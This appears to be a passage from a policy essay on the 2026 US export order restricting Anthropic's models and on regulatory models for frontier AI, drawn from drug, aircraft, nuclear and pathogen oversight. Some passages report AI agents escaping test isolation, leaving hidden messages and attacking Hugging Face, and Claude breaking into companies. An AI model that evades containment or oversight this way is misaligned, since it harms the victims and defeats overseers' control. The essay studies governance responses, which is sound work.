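By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two. It might score high on the others, since the company also told officials that the method was relatively simple. The government would still have to decide which combination of scores justifies an order. It would be unwise to leave that to the companies whose models might be restricted.

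### Was using the models an export?

The legal dispute has several steps, and the government's case gets weaker as it approaches ordinary customers.

The Commerce Department can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a proposed rule or asking for comments. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly for chip exports to specific parties in China. No earlier letter was known to cover every foreign national.

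Lutnick relied on 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses and users in a limited set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this was an odd basis for an order that also covered Canadians and Britons. Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. The department could argue that any foreign user might pass on what they learned, and Lutnick's 26 June letter did refer to "diversion risks". But the same argument would justify restricting almost any technology for everyone abroad.

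He also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Members of Congress later asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process set out in the law's next paragraph. Even if it had, it would still have needed to show that Anthropic was exporting something.

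The regulations define a deemed export as a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, distinguished three things the government might be trying to control.

| What might count as the export | Whom a control would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Customers never receive them |
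| Dangerous answers | Foreigners who get information needed for controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks | Lutnick restricted the models, not particular answers |
| Use of the model | Every foreign user | Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules |

The law applies most clearly to the weights, because they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein thinks some of the models' answers could also qualify, because the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. A ban on all foreign use would then depend on whether Anthropic's filters could stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. He called the legal authority plausible and the facts murky.

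The Harvard essay is more sceptical, calling it "a considerable stretch" to treat a model's reply as a release of the model's technology, because the customer never sees the weights or source code. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to technology does not count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code (the version of a program that a computer runs) from the definition of a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

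Commerce's best reply is that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which the government says Chinese firms have already done to American models on a large scale. But distilling a model takes a huge number of answers. The risk is therefore a good reason to restrict suspicious bulk use, but not to treat a single question from a Canadian lawyer as an export.

Anthropic would have had other defences. The export regulations exempt software already widely available, and courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". President Biden's administration had added model weights to the export-control list, which could have given the government a clearer basis for controlling them, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule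 in May 2025, arguing that it would have stifled innovation.

The order was probably defensible as it applied to people who could obtain the models' weights, but hard to defend as it applied to the hundreds of millions of people who could only type questions.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress was already considering a bill that could have given Commerce a firmer legal basis. The Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026). Before applying those controls, officials would have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie, another law firm.

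The bill mainly targets Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips through the cloud. According to IAPS, a think tank that studies AI policy, Commerce has said in a series of opinions since 2009 that it has no authority over cloud services. IAPS thinks the bill could also affect how the department treats remote access to AI models. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and McCormick's office (2025) acknowledged that existing law "does not explicitly address remote access".

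Critics of the June order can reasonably ask why Congress would need this bill if Commerce already had the power, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt about powers an agency may already have. In June the House bill was with the Senate Banking Committee. If it became law, the dispute over "release" would matter much less, but officials would still need a good reason to call a particular model a serious risk.

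### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Anthropic complied with the order and did not challenge it in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada, so the order would have shut them out even if Anthropic had found a way to keep serving Americans.

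Legion argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and that the models might count as "informational materials", which sanctions law protects. It asked the court to cancel the order and said it would seek a temporary block. It also called Fable 5 "integral" to its platform, although the model had been on sale for only three days.

A week after Legion sued, Lutnick lifted the order. Legion then dropped its case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of arbitrary disruption. No judge decided whether access to a hosted model is an export, so the department could use the same theory again. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can rule on it, unless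 a judge agrees to act within days.

### Would another company have received the same letter?

There is some evidence on both sides of whether the government singled out Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and the Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's tests suggest that many other models could have produced the output that alarmed the White House, but their developers received no such letter.

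An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set, and that any model that did would have to go through the administration. Officials soon asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The administration therefore seems to have had some general policy, although it made a request to OpenAI and gave Anthropic an order with criminal penalties.

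Outsiders cannot apply that policy because officials have not published what "Mythos level" means. The definition matters because Mythos Preview scored higher than GPT-5.5 on one of the two hacking benchmarks in CAISI's July comparison and lower on the other.

Anthropic's defence depends on the view that officials should restrict a model only if it adds to what attackers can already get. Hoefer sees a serious argument for acting on a dangerous ability alone, because nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof may act too late. This argument applies more strongly to open-weight models than to Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off at any time. It still applies to Fable 5 to some extent, because others could copy its abilities by training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation.

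### The questions from Congress

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), asked who had tested the models, whether the department had held others to the same standard, whether Anthropic had seen the evidence, and what it would take to lift the order. They wanted a reply by 26 June, but the department does not appear to have published one. Ted Lieu, who signed the letter, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

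Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his own bureau had done that analysis, he said it was CAISI's job. Yet Anthropic says CAISI found the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials thought even strong safeguards were inadequate for this model, but Kessler published no assessment showing this.

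Kessler also said that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Commerce can therefore impose a worldwide ban with less formal review than it would need to license one foreign customer. The Treasury, the NSA and the National Cyber Director took part informally in June. A formal review might also have given the State Department a chance to ask about Britain's testers, and given someone a reason to write down the evidence. In an emergency, officials could act first and complete the review within a few days.

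Members of both parties were uneasy. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier models but didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

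Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in Executive Order 14409. That process is formally voluntary, but after June a developer that declines to take part has to consider that it might receive a letter too.

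## What powers do governments have over drugs, aircraft, nuclear material and pathogens, and which would work for AI?

When the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026, it published no standard that they had failed and no conditions for restoring them. Drug and aircraft makers know in advance what they have to prove and which agency can stop them. Two days before the order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed such a system for AI, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Others want to copy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the inspectors who count nuclear material. Some of these agencies have weaker powers than people who cite them as models tend to assume.

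| | Who must show safety first | Monitoring afterwards | Who can stop it, and how fast | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | The maker, in trials | Reports of side effects, factory inspections | FDA, but a contested withdrawal can take years | Drug companies' fees and taxpayers |
| Medical devices (US) | The maker, for riskier types | Reports of injuries and faults, factory inspections | FDA can halt distribution at once and order a recall after offering a hearing | Device companies' fees and taxpayers |
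| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer, whose own staff do much of the checking | Flight recorders, incident reports, accident investigators | FAA, within hours | Mostly taxes on tickets and fuel |
| Nuclear plants (US) | The operator | Inspectors based at the plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, same day | Mostly fees from operators |
| Nuclear material (worldwide) | Nobody, but states declare what they have | Inspections, cameras, seals | No inspector can, but the UN Security Council can impose sanctions | Member states |
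| Dangerous pathogens (US) | The laboratory and its staff, who must register | Inspections, reports of losses and leaks | Health or agriculture officials, same day | Taxpayers, though laboratories pay for their own security |
| Chemical weapons (worldwide) | Nobody, because the treaty bans them | Routine inspections of declared sites | No inspector can, but members can refer a case to the UN | Member states |

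### Drugs and medical devices

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to prove to the FDA that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use. Before testing the drug on people, it must file a plan with the agency, and it may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Small trials look for harmful effects, and larger ones usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The FDA aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it. According to Amodei, the whole process typically takes seven to eight years. For medical devices, the requirements depend on the risk, so a pacemaker needs full approval and a bandage needs almost none.

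Once a device is on sale, its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025) puts the number of reports at two to four million a year. The FDA considers this system inadequate because many reports arrive late or incomplete and some never arrive. One company did not report that its warming blanket had burned patients. An FDA investigator discovered the burns during a factory inspection in 2023. The agency sent a warning letter in March 2024, and the company began a recall that December.

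The FDA rarely orders companies to recall medical devices. Companies recalled devices 3,934 times from fiscal year 2020 through 2024, all voluntarily, and in 96 percent of cases the manufacturer had found the problem itself. The FDA has ordered four device recalls since Congress gave it the power in 1990, the last in 1992. It formally requested only one of the recalls in those five years, after first asking the company in November 2022 to remove its unapproved diagnostic devices. That recall began in August 2023.

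The FDA cannot order recalls of most drugs, though it can for controlled substances such as opioids, and for vaccines and other biological products. The agency told Congress in its *FY25 Legislative Proposals* that the great majority of companies agree to a recall when asked, but that some delay for a long time or refuse. The *Protecting Americans from Unsafe Drugs Act of 2026*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in March 2026, would extend the power to all drugs. The FDA can also withdraw a drug's approval, but a company can fight this for years. Agency staff proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in October 2020 after a large trial had found no benefit, but it stayed on the market until April 2023.

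The FDA has ordered few recalls, but a company that knows the agency can order one, and that needs its approval for the next product, has good reason to recall a product voluntarily. An AI developer that turns down CAISI's testers has less to lose.

The FDA can spend $7.069 billion in fiscal 2026, including $3.641 billion in industry fees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). The human drugs programme alone gets about $2.5 billion, 250 times CAISI's appropriation. Since 2021, fee income has grown by almost a third and taxpayer funding by 4 percent, so the agency increasingly depends on the companies it regulates. FDA budget documents show total staff falling from 20,593 in fiscal 2025 to an estimated 18,256 in 2026. GAO found that the agency already had too few people to close recalls on time.

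### Aircraft and the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA approves an aircraft in two main steps, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a paper on licensing AI models. Type certification covers the design and all its parts, and production certification lets the manufacturer build copies. Any failure that would cause a crash must be extremely improbable, which in practice means about one in a billion flight hours.

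Test flights could not prove that a failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. By the same arithmetic that applies to tests of AI, that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years in the air. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the failure rates of the parts. If each of two independent sensors fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

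The FAA has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers, so it appoints some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs. Boeing's 737 MAX showed how this can go wrong. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. Boeing judged that a malfunction would not be catastrophic, partly because it assumed pilots would react within four seconds. But one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic.

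During development, Boeing let MCAS move the tail about four times as far as in the original design. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the change. By November 2016 the agency had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans to Boeing, and about 45 FAA staff were overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who acted for the agency. The FAA also agreed, at Boeing's request, to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

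On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and all 189 people on board died. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAX aircraft could crash over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the MAX the next day, the European Union the day after that, and the United States on 13 March. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020.

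The FAA had the legal power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. It also had an estimate that the danger was serious, but it did not fully understand the software, because the people who understood it best worked for Boeing. Governments could easily have the same problem if they let AI companies certify their own models or hire testers to do it. Amodei suggests that either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. Private testers would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but they would still have a reason to please a developer that could choose and pay them.

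Boeing also gained from treating the MAX as an update. The FAA approved it as an amendment to a 1967 certificate, so Boeing mainly had to justify what had changed. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave it a strong reason to present the changes as small. An AI developer that had to get major new models approved would have a similar reason to call its next model a minor version.

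In 2020 Congress required manufacturers to tell the FAA more about safety-critical systems and gave the agency more control over the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft the next day. It can act that fast because every aircraft has a registration number and an operator who has to obey the agency's orders.

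A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It has roughly 400 staff and can't issue orders, but it can criticise the FAA, which may itself have contributed to an accident. In September 2019 it found that Boeing's assumptions about pilots' reactions had been unrealistic and recommended that the FAA reassess them. Pilots can report near misses to NASA, which removes their names and has no power to punish them. The FAA also usually doesn't penalise pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

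### Nuclear plants and nuclear material

The operator of an American nuclear plant needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and must submit a detailed analysis of what could go wrong. The commission generally keeps at least two inspectors at each plant full time and moves them on after seven years at most, so that they don't become too close to the staff. It can close a plant immediately. In March 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty, and the plant stayed closed for about two years. The commission has a budget of just under $1 billion, most of which it recovers from the companies it regulates.

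The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does something different. It checks that countries do not secretly turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Inspectors measure the material in "significant quantities", each roughly enough for one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For highly enriched uranium, IAEA (2025) gives the goal of detecting the diversion of one such quantity within one month. Inspectors then check the books for each plant:

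material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Measurement errors limit how well inspectors can account for nuclear material. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are off by 1 percent, 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, could be missing without anyone being sure. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and surprise visits.

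In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites and applied safeguards in 190 states, on a safeguards budget of less than €200 million. It can account for declared nuclear material much more easily than it can rule out secret material. According to the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service, the IAEA has concluded for only 75 states that all nuclear material remains in peaceful use, and is still evaluating another 63 that have accepted its broadest inspection rules.

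The system also depends on a country letting inspectors in, since they can report a failure to cooperate but can't force entry. IAEA (2026) records that in January 2026 the agency told Iran it could not rule out diversion of nuclear material without declarations and access to the nuclear sites hit in military attacks.

### Pathogens and chemical weapons

American laboratories must register with federal health or agriculture officials before keeping anthrax, Ebola or any of several dozen other dangerous pathogens and toxins. The FBI checks each person who will have access, and the clearance lasts up to three years. Officials inspect the laboratories, which must keep an inventory and immediately report any theft, loss or release. More than 200 organisations are registered.

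Officials can suspend a laboratory's work immediately, as they did in 2007 at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a researcher had caught brucellosis from a pathogen she was working with. Officials learned of the infection after a campaign group obtained university records, much as outsiders uncovered OpenAI's agents on the Graz wiki. Registration tells officials which laboratories to inspect and whom to punish, but it doesn't ensure that laboratories report their accidents.

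A treaty in force since 1997 bans chemical weapons and requires members to admit inspectors to declared factories and former stockpiles. Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The other country has no right to refuse, although it can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. It may keep the inspectors waiting up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country before letting them into the site. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours.

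No government has ever asked for a challenge inspection. A government that did would have to accuse another country openly, perhaps reveal its own intelligence, and risk embarrassment if the inspectors found nothing. The threat of inspection may still have deterred some cheating, but there is no good way to tell. An AI treaty that relied on challenge inspections would probably have the same problem. Routine visits to every large data centre would be easier to use because they wouldn't require an accusation.

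### Can a developer prove that a model is safe?

An approval system requires agreement on what counts as proof. A drug company names a disease and measures whether patients recover, and an aircraft manufacturer adds up the failure rates of the parts. But nobody can divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, and tests of the whole model are better at revealing danger than at certifying safety. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that the regulated product is hard to define when the same model is built into thousands of other products, and that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of some harms. It concludes that approval would fit frontier AI badly if governments applied it simplistically.

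Even though AI has so many uses, a regulator could look only for particular dangers and leave most uses of a model alone. Drugs also have uses that the FDA never approved, and doctors write roughly one prescription in five for them. Amodei proposes checking models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or deter a release only for these.

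The developer would then have a narrower claim to prove. For example, it might have to show that ten skilled attackers with 200 hours each could not get usable help with a biological weapon. The 200-hour limit would be arbitrary, but so is the usual threshold for statistical significance in drug trials. It matters more that officials set the limit before they see the result. The regulator would also need the power to reopen its decision, since another attacker might later succeed in far less time.

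Frequent updates are harder to handle. AI models are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months, according to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*. A ten-month review would therefore take up between two-thirds and all of a model's useful life, while a 30-day review would take up at most a tenth. The FDA partly solves this problem for medical devices that contain AI by letting a manufacturer describe in advance which changes it plans to make and how it will test them, and then make those changes without a new application. A frontier developer could do the same for new filters or faster responses, but hardly for a new round of training that might produce unplanned abilities.

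A rule about releases would also have missed the accidents of summer 2026, because they happened during training and testing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests starting oversight before training. Companies would first tell the government about planned frontier training runs. Later they might have to submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like the safety cases for nuclear plants. Eventually some runs might need regulators' approval in advance, as rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments do.

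The FDA's rule for human trials seems a better starting point than its rule for sales. Under a similar rule, a developer would file its plan for a dangerous test, including how it would isolate the agents, and could begin after 30 days unless officials objected. OpenAI would have had to explain in advance how it would keep its agents offline. An expert reader might not have spotted the weakness, but someone outside the company would have known about the test.

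### Recall, counting and inspection

A hosted model is easier to withdraw than almost any physical product. Anthropic switched off two models everywhere in under five hours. By contrast, 62 percent of the medical device recalls that began between 2020 and 2024 were still unfinished when GAO analysed them, because somebody has to find each pump or implant. A power like the FAA's to ground aircraft would therefore work well for hosted models, provided that officials set conditions for lifting the order. It wouldn't work for open-weight models, because nobody controls the copies. Approval before release therefore matters most for the models that are hardest to recall.

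Nuclear accounting works badly for AI models. It can detect stolen plutonium because some is missing from the store, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Chips are scarce enough to count, but the amount that matters keeps changing. The significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kilograms, is stable because it reflects the physics of bombs. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a limit on chips would have to shrink to a ninth of its size within two years to restrict the same ability.

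The pathogen rules would be more useful for AI. Under similar rules, a regulator could register the companies that hold the weights of the most dangerous models and check the staff who can copy them. This would help against theft by insiders, though not against a company's own decisions. The pathogen rules bar people with certain criminal records and citizens of a few listed countries. Unlike the June order, they do not exclude every foreigner, so a company could keep most of its foreign researchers.

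Resident inspectors would also be affordable because so few companies build frontier models. Placing two at each of six companies would need only 12 people. They might have heard about the messages that OpenAI's agents were leaving in May, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Inspectors would need enough technical knowledge to understand what they heard, and the companies would try to hire them.

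### Investigating AI accidents

Of all these practices, accident investigation would be the easiest to adopt. Investigators don't need to agree on how safe a model should be before release, and their work doesn't delay releases. They can also examine a model that only its developer uses. OpenAI set the limits of METR and Redwood Research's inquiry, but a public board with the safety board's powers could have demanded the earlier records too.

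Plane crashes are obvious, but the victims of Claude's break-ins noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. An AI board would therefore need companies to report near misses and to keep detailed logs for a fixed period, as airlines must carry flight recorders. The final report on a crash often takes more than a year, by which time an AI developer might have replaced the model. The safety board also publishes preliminary findings about 30 days after many accidents, and an AI board could make that its main deadline.

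More reports would not automatically make people safer. The FDA receives millions of them and still depends on companies to find most defects. The AI board would need to focus on serious cases and publish its findings, and another body would need the power to act on them. GAO judges oversight, including that of laboratories handling dangerous pathogens, by five elements: independence, the ability to carry out reviews, technical expertise, transparency and the authority to enforce. An accident board without a regulator would lack the authority to enforce, even if it had the other four.

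### License the model or regulate its uses?

People have argued about licensing AI models for several years. The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes early statements on both sides. Markus Anderljung and his co-authors suggested requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson opposed what they called an "FDA for Algorithms". The main dangers were then mostly predictions. By 2026 frontier models had broken into real companies, and the proposals had become more specific.

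OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans eight days apart. The main difference, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), is that the government can block or reverse a release under Anthropic's plan, while OpenAI's evaluator can't block one. The paper adds that most of what OpenAI's plan needs to work does not exist yet. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill in September that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and give the government power to block unsafe models.

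The Ban Superintelligence Act goes much further. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a new Department of Artificial Intelligence that would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI and decide what "advanced" means. Companies would have to give the department complete access to their systems and buildings, and the worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years. These powers would be closer to nuclear licensing than to anything the FDA does.

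Opponents of licensing would mostly regulate what people do with AI. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, prefers applying existing laws within each industry. A bank regulator already knows what a bad lending decision looks like, and the FDA already reviews AI that reads medical scans. A lending rule also still applies when the bank changes its model. For discrimination, bad medical advice and faulty products, regulating uses is probably the better approach.

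Regulating uses of AI works much less well for hacking and weapons. Attackers already break the law and won't apply to a regulator for approval, so the last company that can reliably stop them is often the one that supplies the model. Rules on use may also miss an accident during training, which may not involve a customer or an industry. The EU regulates both uses and general-purpose models, which suggests that the choice between them is less stark than it seems in the American debate.

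Delay is a more serious objection to licensing. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding up a frontier model could do more harm than holding up a medical treatment, because one model might help with drug discovery, diagnosis and cybersecurity at once. But people could still use the previous model during the review, so they would lose only the new model's improvements, and only until the review ends. That loss will usually be small if the review takes a month, but it could be large if defenders need the new model to find weaknesses before attackers do, which is a good reason to give defenders access during the review.

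Opponents also fear that politicians will misuse licensing powers. The Cato Institute argues that an AI regulator would probably punish companies the government disliked, and that the risk is especially high for products that can create speech. It cites the order against Anthropic, which came ten days after an executive order had disclaimed any licensing regime. The case supports Cato's concern, because officials were clearly willing to use whatever power they had. It is also evidence for licensing, because the lack of a licensing law did not protect Anthropic and left the company without published criteria to appeal to.

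Under a licensing system, officials could do damage less visibly, by asking for one more test before approving a model. A deadline after which a model counts as approved, like the 30-day rule for drug trials, would make this harder. Amodei also wants explicit protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Lorica asks who would set the criteria and decide whether a model is safe enough, and no current proposal has a convincing answer. Leaving that judgement to the developer is risky, as the Boeing case showed, and so is leaving it to a few presidential advisers, as the events of June showed.

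Large companies might welcome licensing, because smaller rivals would find it harder to get a licence. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposal would bring accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its own dominance. The direct costs should not exclude many competitors. The FDA charges about $4.7 million to review a new drug application with clinical data, while a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Ten fees of that size a year would bring in almost five times CAISI's appropriation. The greater danger is that the biggest companies would help write tests that suited their own methods. Independent testers could reduce this danger, but not if the industry paid their salaries directly.

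The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) praises CAISI for working with companies and learning from them, and contrasts this with European compliance and penalties. Companies may share less with an agency that can refuse them permission, though drug companies tell the FDA a great deal because they can't sell without its approval. The government would probably need Congress to authorize mandatory vetting. In a Lawfare discussion in May 2026, Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, examined why the executive branch lacks clear legal authority for it.

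Car regulation offers a compromise. American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal standards, without waiting for approval. The government then crash-tests some of the cars and publishes the results, as ABC News notes in its comparison with AI testing. It can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Similar rules could work for hosted models, because officials who discovered a danger after release could still have the model changed or switched off. They couldn't do that once a model's weights had been published or an experiment's agents had escaped. Approval in advance therefore makes most sense before publishing weights or running experiments from which agents could escape, and only for models with abilities dangerous enough to justify the wait.

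## What would adequate capacity require, and what would keep it from being abused?

An agency that approved open-weight releases or dangerous experiments in advance would need people who can judge a developer's evidence, computers to repeat the developer's tests, and staff on call at night. It could also seriously harm a company, so the limits on its power would matter as much as its budget.

### What an agency would have to pay for

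The table gives a rough estimate for an American testing agency. The staff numbers and prices are assumptions, not published costs.

| Requirement | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 120 people at $350,000 each, including benefits and overheads | $42 million |
| Secure computing | 1,000 H100 chips, rented all year at $2.50 an hour | $22 million |
| Cleared facilities | Guarded offices, closed networks, a laboratory with industrial controllers | $10 million |
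| Experiments | Uplift studies, unpublished software flaws, outside experts | $10 million |
| Incident desk | Three posts staffed day and night, 16 people at $250,000 each | $4 million |
| Rehearsals | Four a year at $500,000 each | $2 million |

The total is $90 million a year, nine times CAISI's appropriation and about as much as AISI gets. Other reasonable assumptions could halve or double it. Even doubled, it would be less than a tenth of what the FDA's human drugs programme costs.

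Pay is the largest item and probably the hardest to arrange. The general federal pay scale ends just below $200,000, while AI companies have advertised research jobs at more than $300,000, not counting shares. The estimate assumes some salaries above the federal limit, so Congress would have to make an exception, as it has for bank regulators. AISI adds a technical allowance to civil-service pay and has advertised research jobs at up to £145,000. Although that is far less than the companies offer, AISI has recruited people who find flaws in the companies' models, so an agency can compete without matching the companies' salaries.

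A top-secret clearance often takes more than six months, and many AI researchers can't normally get one because they are foreign citizens. An agency therefore has to hire well before an emergency, and it should keep some of its work unclassified so that foreigners can do it.

Tests of a hosted model mostly run on the provider's servers. The agency needs its own chips to run open-weight models, to grade answers with another model, and to test agents that have to stay on a closed network.

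The incident desk is cheap by comparison. It would have three posts staffed day and night, filled by an engineer who can reproduce an attack, a lawyer who can draft an order, and an official who knows whom to call at each company. Each post takes 8,760 hours a year, and one person covers about 1,700 of them after leave and training. Each post therefore needs just over five people, and all three need 16. The agency should rehearse with unannounced calls, including at night and on public holidays, and measure the time from the first report to a confirmed shutdown.

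Standing access agreements cost little and save weeks if they settle which version of a model the testers get, who may log in and what the testers may publish. They should also cover unreleased models. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who warns that companies and officials will be under pressure to rush tests before a release. She would rather assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter. For six companies, that means 24 assessments a year. The 120 specialists could form 12 teams of ten, each doing two assessments a year, which leaves time for research and emergencies.

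### Who should do the testing?

Officials can test models themselves, accredit outside assessors, or let companies run their own tests and check the results.

| | Government testers | Accredited outside assessors | Companies' tests, checked by officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | Pressure from politicians and from agencies that use the models | Dependence on developers for money or access | The developer judges its own product |
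| Delay | Weeks, longer if staff are busy | Weeks, plus time to arrange access | Shortest, because testing is part of development |
| Secrecy | Testers can use classified attacks but may hide too much | Only cleared assessors can use classified attacks | Officials may not learn what the company left untested |
| Cost to taxpayers | Highest | Industry fees can cover much of it | Lowest |

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed adding outside assessors to the classified scheme under Executive Order 14409. The Pentagon would choose them from the federally funded research and development centers, which are independent organisations that work mainly for the government. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's national security center, a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.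 Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Cleared officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use.

The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on what an organisation does.

The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because these centers already have contracts, technical staff and secure buildings. That is plausible for a few models a year. But Congress limits how much work the Pentagon can buy from its research centers, so AI tests might displace other projects.

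The centers would also be more independent of developers than of the government. The Pentagon sponsors all four, and the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center would be checking its own sponsor's judgement. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes a new research center under the Commerce Department, which would avoid this problem. But the new center would also help promote American AI products abroad, which would be awkward if it had to publish bad news about them.

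California has chosen private organisations to verify AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the state must certify independent verification organisations by 1 January 2028 (Stan, *California is deciding who may verify AI*, 2026). They will review models for safety risks and recommend changes (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). A companion law creates a register of AI auditors, and from January 2029 only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). Illinois already has a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

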